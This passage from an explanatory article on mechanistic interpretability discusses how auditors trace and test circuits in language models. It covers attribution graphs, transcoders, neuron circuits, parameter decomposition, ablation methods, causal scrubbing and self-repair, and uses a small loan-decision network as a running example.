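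Suppose the output gets 90% of its influence from one feature and 10% from an error term, and that feature gets 70% of its own influence from a word in the prompt and 30% from another error term. The replacement score is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Errors compound along a path, so this score is usually much lower than the completeness score. A five-step path that loses 10% at each step keeps 59% of the influence.

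*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base that keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all 36 layers, instead of 10 in every layer. Training can then use more features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to imitate. Averaged over 100 prompts, the replacement score was 0.617 and the completeness score was 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for 10 features per layer.

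Even in this improved version, about 38% of the influence on the output starts from error terms. The prompts were also fairly favourable, since the researchers used only those the model had completed correctly. The substitute leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Each doubling of the number of features lowered the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the share would take more than 70 times as many features.

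The scores also depend on how many features are active. One transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues used for comparison imitated the MLP layers worst of all, yet it had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute the high score to the transcoder's 452 active features per token, which gave the graph more paths for influence to follow. Auditors who compare these scores should therefore compare the number of active features too.

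Average scores can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with its letters scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. The substitute probably imitates the model worst on unusual inputs like this one, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to explain.

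### The same output by a different route

An exact match on one prompt is no evidence that the substitute works like the model, because the error terms guarantee the match. If every feature were switched off, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact.

Small error terms don't prove it either. The lender's network from the first section gave a score of 4 to the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1. Suppose someone replaced its four hidden units with a single feature equal to income plus debt. This also gives 4, with no error term, so the graph would get perfect completeness and replacement scores. But the substitute counts debt in the applicant's favour. If the debt rises to 2, the real score falls to 1 and the lender refuses the loan, while the substitute's score rises to 5.

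A transcoder trained on billions of tokens is unlikely to be this wrong about common inputs, especially since it has to match every layer, not just the final output. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the network's, and that the difference would show up only on other kinds of text.

The Copenhagen example may be a case of this. In the graph from the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. If it really happens in the model, the cross-layer graph's shorter path is easier to read but wrong. Training may favour such shortcuts because, as Zhuo and colleagues note, an early feature can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

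Arithmetic raises a similar doubt. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, replicated and extended the method. They say transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, which it can do without preserving the arrangement.

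### Changing features in the original model

A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features inside that model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions.

In the acronym example, the researchers suppressed a group of features by setting all of them to the negative of their original values, and the effects agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA" at the start of the acronym.

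The researchers ran a similar test on Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. In the graph, one group of paths works out the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

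These experiments are less demanding than they look. The researchers freeze the attention patterns, so testing a direct edge between two features repeats practically the same calculation and is almost certain to succeed. The later, indirect effects are the main test of the graph. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so they pushed it to a negative value, which it would never have in normal use.

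Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graph across 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The ranking of these effects correlated at 0.72 with the ranking the graph predicted. A feature's influence in the graph also predicted the effect of ablating it on the output better than its activation did, so the graph adds information beyond a log of which features were active.

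The evidence is weaker for longer paths. Researchers made the same change in the adjusted substitute and in the original model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over the following layers and were slightly worse in the largest transcoders. A path from an applicant's details to a decision would probably run through many layers, and the substitute is least reliable over paths that long.

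### What the graph doesn't show

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally". The graph leaves out the more interesting part, which is how the model found that word, presumably by attending to what had followed "Aunt" before.

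In another example, Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly chose B, 1945. According to the graph, the answer came from a feature that is active on the text after the letter B, but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of a loan decision could easily have the same gap if the model picks its answer from a list such as "approve" and "refuse".

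Attention is difficult to add because a head scores each token by multiplying a query by a key, and many features contribute to both. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, and 100 active features on each side make 10,000 pairs. Lindsey and colleagues mention a later extension that accounts for attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models when they wrote.

The graph also contains only active features, but sometimes the important fact is that a feature was off, as h4 was for the lender's first applicant. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why Haiku made up facts about someone, an auditor would need to know why those features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented Michael Batkin.

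Finally, the features may be too specific for comparing cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two nearly identical loan applications could therefore produce graphs with different features even if the model treated them the same way. Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" and note that they can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but do not directly show how it adds in general.

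The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They noticed the error because they could test the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. An auditor can't test every possible input for a feature that seems to represent financial risk.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

These problems would matter less if auditors didn't need a substitute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as small as learned features do.

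Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons in two ways. First, researchers had often used the output of the MLP layer, which mixes all its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had chosen the members of a circuit with integrated gradients, a scoring method that can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's non-linear step, much as in an attribution graph. RelP then scores each neuron by multiplying its change in activation by its effect on the output. They used the frozen version only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuit on the original model.

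The main task was grammatical agreement in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should rate "does" as more likely than "do". A circuit of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both the sufficiency and necessity tests. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions that require getting from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

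The agreement comparison doesn't directly test cross-layer transcoders, because its learned features came from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations without imitating the layer's computation. Subject-verb agreement is also a much simpler task than most decisions that need an audit. And a circuit of 200 neurons may not be readable, since the neurons may be polysemantic.

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to the neurons and found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if what it reads and what it writes both closely match a single neuron. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were typically a minority of all features but accounted for about half or more of the activations in late layers.

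The neuron features were also more likely to reappear when training was repeated. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points and looked for features that appeared in both. In the pair with about 32,000 features each, some 9,800 features had a match, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features each, only 22,000 had a match, which is close to the 20,480 neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately. An auditor can hardly present a feature as a step in the model's reasoning if it disappears when the transcoder is retrained.

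They also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of response. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. So the other features helped to reproduce the layer's output but captured almost none of how that output changes with the input.

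This evidence has gaps. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate the substantial number of features that recurred without matching a neuron in transcoders that use JumpReLU, as Anthropic's do. They tested responses only to very small changes, and their main results concern separate transcoders for each layer. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least, which fits the suspicion that the model itself does not use these shortcuts.

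However, neurons were clearly harder to interpret than transcoder features over the full range of activations, though about as easy when only the strongest activations were considered. In their word-pair test, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a suitable transcoder feature for 75.6% of the pairs, whereas neurons in dense models almost always failed. In another case, the model represented the colour red with three neurons that each responded to other things too, while the transcoder had features for red alone. A path through neurons is more likely to be the one the model took, but an auditor may find it harder to say what the steps mean.

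### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of simpler components. It then tries to identify which ones the network needs to process a given input.

In the lender's network, hidden unit h1 uses income minus debt, and h2 uses income plus debt. We can split their weights into one component that adds income to both sums and another that subtracts debt from the first sum and adds it to the second. For an applicant without debt, removing the second component changes nothing, so the trace needs only the first. If we instead made one component for each unit, the same applicant's trace would need both. Parameter decomposition looks for the split in which a typical input needs as few components as possible.

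The versions differ mainly in how they determine which components matter for an input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates this from gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues published a stochastic version, which learns to predict how important each component is for each input. During training, it randomly weakens the components it predicted to be unimportant. If this changes the output, the prediction was wrong and training corrects it.

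In principle, this method suits an audit well because its components belong to the model itself and it selects them for each input. But like a transcoder, it requires training on text, and it has had much less testing on large models. Yan and colleagues tried VPD, a 2026 successor by Bushnaq and others, on single matrices. Its original form didn't reproduce the model's behaviour closely enough for them to compare circuits, but a form modified to imitate the matrix's output did. However, Yan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and replacing one matrix is a narrow test of VPD.

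Their own method, sparse weight decomposition, is the one described earlier that replaces a matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. It chooses them to minimise the average of

|hW − hAB|²

over a sample of the model's real activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero entries.

Unlike the other versions, this method splits the matrix without regard to what individual inputs require. Yan and colleagues rank the units between A and B afterwards, using examples of a task, so an auditor would have to repeat the ranking for the decision in question. They also offer a variant that uses only the weights, so no one has to decide what sample text is representative.

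Standard techniques such as singular value decomposition can split any matrix into components without error, but each component generally reads from nearly every input and writes to nearly every output. To get components with only a few connections, Yan and colleagues had to accept an approximation.

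## Testing whether a traced path produced the output

All these methods deliver candidate paths, and the auditor still has to test each candidate on the original network. The lender's network from the first section is small enough to show how such a test can go wrong. Its first applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, scored

2·h1 + h2 − h3 − 3·h4 = 4 + 4 − 4 − 0 = 4

and the lender approves anything above 1.5.

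One auditor named h1 as the path. Setting the other three units to zero leaves the score at 4, so h1 passes the sufficiency test. Setting only h1 to zero lowers the score to 0 and reverses the decision, so h1 also passes the necessity test. The auditor who named h2 gets the same scores on both tests, so two paths with no unit in common both pass.

The sufficiency test flatters h1 because it removes h2 and h3 together, and on this application they happen to cancel. For any real applicant,

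h2 − h3 = (x1 + x2) − (2·x2 + 2) = x1 − x2 − 2

which is zero only when income exceeds debt by exactly 2. If the applicant's debt rises to 2, h1 is 1, h2 is 5 and h3 is 6. The full network then gives 2 + 5 − 6 = 1 and the lender declines, but h1 alone gives 2 and approves. In general, h1 alone would approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt by more than 0.75, while the real cutoff is about 1.17.

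### What to put in a unit's place

These tests used zeros, but an auditor can also use averages or values from another input. Take the second applicant from earlier, with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, whose four units are 0, 5, 8 and 1 and whose score is −6. For the first applicant, the three choices give these scores:

| Replacement value | Score when only h1 is kept | Score when only h2 is replaced |
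|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 (approve) | 0 (decline) |
| Average of the two applicants | 1 (decline) | 4.5 (approve) |
| The second applicant's value | −2 (decline) | 5 (approve) |

Under zero ablation, h1 is sufficient and h2 is indispensable. The other two methods reverse both findings.

Zero ablation removes everything a unit passes on, including any part that is the same for every input. An auditor can use it to find out whether the network needs the unit at all. But the unit may never be zero in normal use. For real applicants, h3 is always at least 2, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state that no applicant could cause. In a large model, such values can disturb later layers and ruin the output for reasons unrelated to the path.

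Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average, which removes what is particular to this input. An auditor can use it to test whether this applicant's departure from the average mattered. The result depends on which applicants the auditor averages over, and the averages can form an impossible combination. Here h1 averages 1 and h4 averages 0.5, but no applicant can turn on both units, because one turns on only when income exceeds debt and the other only when debt exceeds income.

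Resample ablation replaces a unit's value with the value it takes on another input. When researchers choose that input to differ from the original in one important respect, they usually call the method activation patching. It shows which units account for the difference in the network's output between the two inputs. Each replacement value is one the unit really takes, but combining it with the other units' values may create a state that no input would produce. The method also misses every step that the two inputs share.

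An auditor can also patch in the other direction, starting from the second applicant's score of −6 and copying in the first applicant's units one at a time. Copying h1 adds 4 points, h2 subtracts 1, h3 adds 4 and h4 adds 3, which together make up the 10-point difference between the two applicants. The changes add up to the full difference only because all four units feed straight into a sum. Unit h4 contributed nothing to the first applicant's score, but it accounts for 3 of the 10 points that separate the approval from the refusal.

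Many researchers also correct the sufficiency score for what remains when they ablate everything. Arora and colleagues calculate

(output with only the path kept − output with everything ablated) / (full output − output with everything ablated)

Replacing all four units' values with their averages across the two applicants gives a score of −1, so h1 gets (1 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.4. Replacing them with zeros instead gives h1 a perfect 1.

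### How far published scores depend on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that the same problem affects well-known circuits. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ablation method.

Miller and colleagues mainly examined the circuit that lets GPT-2 finish the sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The researchers who found the circuit had reported that it kept 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices, such as ablating single connections instead of whole attention heads, or using values from other prompts instead of averages. Depending on the combination of choices, the result ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

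The score even depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. In an invented example, the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. The example also shows that a good average can hide a circuit that is wrong on every prompt. On the real circuit, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

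Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x. One connection in it carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its values with those from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros removes the positions and breaks the model. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss the correct circuit because earlier researchers had defined it using zeros, while the searches used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three searches found the circuit perfectly.

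An auditor therefore has to decide what the path should explain before choosing an ablation. Testing a path that explains why the model gave a loan decision at all, rather than unrelated text such as a recipe, requires zero ablation or something like it. If the auditor only wants to know why the model refused the application, comparing it with approved applications is more suitable.

Later papers describe further ways to get a misleading score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a researcher who traces individual connections but tests whole units may credit the circuit with connections that are not in the trace. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected attention heads in Llama models and set the others to zero. In the larger model, the heads chosen by one method gave the best sufficiency scores for several languages, but removing them did much less damage than removing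 the heads chosen by a competing method. The paper suggests that the model had other heads that could do the same work, or that the sufficiency test had zeroed heads that were interfering. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also reports a separate score for removal, since other parts of a model may compensate for a missing circuit.

### Testing what each step means

Sufficiency and necessity tests check which units belong to a path, but not whether the auditor is right about what those units compute. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests both at once.

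The researcher first writes down what each important part of the network supposedly computes and which inputs it depends on. A program then replaces every activation with one from a randomly chosen input that should make no difference if this account is right. For a part that is supposedly unimportant, the program can use any other input. For a part that supposedly represents some quantity, it picks an input on which that quantity is the same. The program repeats this at every step, working backwards from the output, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the model still performs as well as before, the account passes the test.

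Suppose an auditor claims that only h1 matters and that it represents income minus debt. For the first applicant, whose difference is 2, the program can take h1 from someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, which leaves h1 at 2. The program can take the other units from anyone. If it takes them from the second applicant, the score falls to 4 + 5 − 8 − 3 = −2, so the claim fails.

A better account is that h2 and h3 together also track income minus debt. If both values come from the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, each is 8, so they cancel and the score stays at 4. But if an auditor claims that h2 and h3 each represent the difference separately, the program must be allowed to take them from different people. With h2 from that applicant and h3 from someone with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, the score is 4 + 8 − 6 = 6 rather than 4. The method therefore rejects that claim,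 even though it identifies the right units.

When researchers call a part of a model unimportant, they usually mean that it holds no information relevant to the task, not that the model could do without it. Redwood Research therefore prefers to replace the part's value with its value on a random input, rather than with zero or an average. This removes the relevant information while keeping the part within its normal range.

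When the method was applied to real models, the explanations it tested preserved only part of each model's performance. One test used a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Partial accounts of how it works preserved 88% and 84% of its performance, but the complete account, which made more specific claims, preserved only 72%. Another test used a common description of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. That description preserved 35%, and it took several additions to raise the figure to 86%.

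A false account can still pass the test. If two quantities always vary together in the test data, the method can't show which one a unit represents. It also needs suitable inputs to borrow from, and an unusual loan application may have no match. If an account omits the parts that suppress a behaviour, such as h3 in the loan network, the parts it includes can seem to explain more than they do.

One of the method's developers later wrote that its main result was negative and had led the team to stop working on interpretability. The developer thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that researchers should instead judge their tools by how well they do on practical tasks.

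### A small circuit for a nonsense task

An automatic search that tries huge numbers of combinations can find coincidences in a real model like the exact cancellation between the two units in the loan example, even though that example might look contrived. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 Anthropic Fellows Program replication of Gao and colleagues' work, mentioned earlier.

Its author trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and searched them for circuits much as Gao and colleagues had. In one task, the model reads the start of a sentence about someone called Leo or Rita and has to continue with "he" or "she". A circuit of about ten nodes was enough. The author then changed the task so that the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would learn this rule from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed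 it more than 95% of the time. The search must have assembled this circuit from parts that normally do something else. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, though a 30-node circuit is still small.

The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head finds the name by attending strongly to it. The pruned circuit had lost the parts that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still gave the right pronoun because pruning had kept only values that are large on names and almost zero elsewhere. An auditor reading this circuit would describe a way of finding the name that the full model doesn't use.

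Some nodes also had a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In a pruned circuit, one node distinguished questions from statements and helped choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. An auditor who labels a node by what it does in the pruned model can therefore mislabel its role in the full model.

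A third experiment tested whether circuits found on one set of prompts also work on related ones. Each prompt had two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", and the right continuation was the pronoun for the first person, here "him". The search used only prompts with one man and one woman. On these, a circuit can also succeed by a shortcut, which is to read the second name and choose the opposite gender. The search was run 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got such prompts right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

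Normalisation may cause part of the problem. A pruned model writes less to the residual stream, so dividing the stream by its own size magnifies what is left, and a few nodes can do what normally takes many. Fixing the divisor at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. On same-gender prompts, these circuits held up better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one.

These results don't show that weight-sparse training has failed. The author blames the pruning method and says that the experiments reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. The author also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. In hindsight, the author thought averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes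 that the full model then made on new inputs, which is evidence that a search can't produce as easily.

### Removing units at random or with an adversary

In reply to the replication, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposed removing many different subsets of what lies outside the path, instead of removing all of it at once. The auditor would choose the subsets at random or use an adversarial search to find the most damaging one.

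In the loan network, this exposes the h1 path immediately. Let a and b be the shares of h2 and h3 that remain, each between 0 and 1. The first applicant's score is then

4 + 4·a − 4·b

The ordinary sufficiency test covers only a = b = 0. An adversary would choose a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 0 and reverses the decision. If the auditor switches h2 and h3 fully on or off at random, one combination in four reverses it. If the auditor uses random shares instead, the decision reverses only about 7% of the time, so the test needs more attempts. In a network with thousands of units, random choices could easily miss a rare combination that reverses the decision.

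*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that tests components at random and counts them as unimportant only if removing any of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor, VPD, which adds an adversary to the tests.

They show why the stricter rule is useful with a deliberately absurd decomposition that has a separate component for every training example, each reproducing the model's output on that example alone. Keeping only the matching component would always reproduce the model's output, but the components would amount to a lookup table and explain nothing about the model. The stricter rule excludes them because they would interfere with one another when switched on together. It also lets auditors combine explanations of different cases. The h1 and h2 paths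 can't be combined this way, because each gives a score of 4 by itself but together they give 8.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. For each token, a helper network marked about 205 of the roughly 10,000 components in use as important. The adversary then adjusted the strength of the unmarked components step by step to change the output as much as possible. The team measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

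| Steps the adversary took | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense. After 320 steps, the output was entirely different, although the adversary had changed only components that were supposed to be unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

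But too powerful an adversary will also break good explanations. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each add or subtract 0.001 at random. Together they typically change the score by about 0.1, which hardly matters. An adversary that removes only the parts that add something can lower the score by about 5, more than the first applicant's whole score. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same settings across a whole batch of text, so it can't tailor them to the noise on one input.

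They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the changes people might realistically make and the inputs people care about. An auditor of a loan model might write down those changes and inputs before seeing the path, because it would be tempting afterwards to choose ones to which the path is robust.

### Comparing a path with chance

A score of 0.9 means little unless the auditor knows what a random path would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits, two from networks compiled from known programs and four from trained transformers.

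Three of the tests are strict. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. For independence, the performance of the model without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's. For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

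Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for induction passed the independence and minimality tests, and one that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test. The Mary and John circuit passed none. A circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year also passed none, and the team could remove about half of its edges without making it less faithful.

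These circuits still did far better than chance. The Mary and John circuit and the years circuit matched the full model more closely than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the entire model. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random edges outside it.

The strict tests have weaknesses, however. The equivalence test checks only how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a difference, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

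Removing a traced path can do more damage than removing random parts of the network, even if the path reveals little about the decision. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five language models. Removing a circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers usually did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, and with a second method the difference was 5.4 points. These circuits consist largely of parts that the model also needs for other tasks.

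Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied greatly between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% in circuits made of the larger parts. A neuron path traced for one applicant may therefore not apply to the next.

The auditor should also check whether the search finds the same path when repeated. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from limited data, and recommends repeating the search on new samples and measuring how much the results overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a widely used search method finds noticeably different circuits when given a new sample of the same kind of prompt, and offers a more stable alternative. *Certified Circuits*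 (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the data won't alter the circuit. In 40 runs on each of 100 classes of images, its circuits overlapped by 97% on average. Even a stable search could return the same wrong path every time, just as every repeat of the zero-ablation test on the first applicant would return the h1 path.

### Tests to run before relying on a trace

No single test catches every kind of bad path, so an auditor needs several, with the pass marks fixed in advance.

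| What the auditor does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Keeps only the path, and replaces the rest with zeros, with averages and with values from comparable cases | The path depends on one kind of replacement |
| Removes the path, and separately removes random parts of the same number and type | The model has another route to the output, or any damage would have had the same effect |
| Removes random and adversarially chosen subsets of everything outside the path | Parts left out of the path matter but happen to cancel |
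| Compares activations and attention inside the isolated path with those in the full model | The path reaches the output by steps the model didn't take |
| Uses the path to predict decisions on nearly identical cases and on cases designed to fool it, and reports the worst results as well as the average | The path fits this case by coincidence |
| Removes the path while the model makes unrelated decisions | The path consists of general machinery |
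| Repeats the search with new random starting points and new samples | The path is partly an accident of the search |
| Runs the same search on a nonsense task | The search can find a path for almost anything |

In the loan network, a path made of h1, h2 and h3 does much better than h1 alone. It gives the right score for every applicant whose income is at least as high as their debt, and reducing h4 partly or fully to zero doesn't change those scores. But the path fails if the auditor gives h4 the second applicant's value of 1, because the first applicant's score then falls to 4 − 3 = 1 and the lender declines. Only the whole network, with all four units, passes every replacement. Requiring a path in a large model to pass every replacement could make it too long to read, so the auditor has to decide which replacements matter for the case and report the ones that the shorter path fails.

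## When there is no single path to find

Better search methods and more careful tests would prevent some of the failures described so far. Others would remain even if the auditor could run every possible experiment, because the network has several paths to the output, or because its one path is too long to summarise.

### Two reasons for one refusal

Suppose a lender screens applicants with a network that has two hidden units. Unit u1 is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and u2 is 1 if the applicant gave a false address and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses anyone for whom u1 + u2 is at least 1, so the network computes a logical OR. If an applicant has done both, setting either unit to zero still leaves a sum of 1, and the lender still refuses. An auditor who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither contributed to the refusal.

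Lawyers know this problem from the "but for" test, which counts an act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test breaks down when two people light separate fires, each big enough to burn down the same house. Neither fire counts as a cause under the test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that handles such cases. Roughly, an event is a cause if changing it would change the outcome under some permitted setting of the other variables. In the early versions, the auditor may first set u2 to zero. The refusal then depends on u1, so u1 is a cause, and u2 is a cause for the same reason. In Halpern's later version, the auditor may hold other variables only at their actual values. Neither unit is then a cause by itself, but the two together are,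 because the decision reverses only when both are set to zero. Under either version, the auditor can report that the missed payment and the false address were each enough for a refusal.

Holding other units at their real values also reveals backups. Let m be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and change the two units to

u1 = m and u2 = ReLU(m − u1)

For an applicant with a missed payment, u1 is 1 and u2 is 0. If the auditor sets u1 to 0, u2 rises to 1 and the lender still refuses, so the decision doesn't change, just as in the OR network. But if the auditor sets u1 to 0 while freezing u2 at its recorded value of 0, the sum falls to 0 and the lender approves. So u1 caused the refusal, and u2 would have taken over only if u1 had failed. In the OR network, freezing u2 at its recorded value of 1 would have preserved the refusal.

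### Self-repair in language models

Language models contain backups of this kind. Researchers tracing GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John sentences found attention heads that wrote the right name mainly after the usual heads were removed. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that when they removed a whole attention layer from a language model, a later layer often compensated for part of the effect. They called this the Hydra effect, now more generally known as self-repair. In later experiments, the repair was usually incomplete, varied between prompts, and came partly from normalisation.

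Normalisation can cause self-repair without any backup unit. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, 6 and 8, and the model divides both by the vector's length, which is 10. The first result, 0.6, is the score of the right word. One head contributed 2 of the 6. Removing that head leaves 4 and 8, and the score would fall to 0.4 if the divisor stayed the same. But the vector's length also falls, to about 8.94, so the score is about 0.45. The smaller divisor restores about a quarter of the loss.

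An auditor can measure the head's direct effect on the output by freezing the divisor and the later layers at their recorded values, as in the backup example. But a head may do its normal work by passing information to those later layers, and freezing them hides that work too. The auditor therefore has to run the test both with and without freezing. A large difference between the results means that the later layers either compensated for the head or carried its signal.

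An auditor can also look for everything the output depends on, instead of one path to it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define a blocking set as a group of parts that, if altered, break every circuit that would otherwise work. In the OR network, each unit is a working circuit, and the only blocking set is the pair. Hadad et al. prove that if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, the smallest circuit is the smallest selection with at least one part from every blocking set. The blocking set may be more useful to an auditor than the circuit, because the auditor can use it to tell the applicant that correcting the address alone would not have changed the decision.

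Sparse training has not removed redundancy. The Sparse Transformer still predicted "mirror" without the three neurons that were enough to produce it. Gao and colleagues also had to leave duplicates out of their description of the bracket circuit, even though a limit on weights favors dropping spare copies, which use up connections that could do other work.

### Sixteen circuits for one function

In the OR network, both paths were real reasons for the refusal. An auditor can also find several circuits that produce the same output but support incompatible explanations of it.

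Hadad and colleagues describe a small example with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Six parts each compute a value from these inputs, and the output is the XOR of the six values, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | x2 XOR x2, which is always 0 |

The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the output always equals x2. Of the 64 subsets of the parts, 16 compute x2 correctly on every input. All 16 also pass the necessity test, because setting the chosen parts to zero makes the output always 0.

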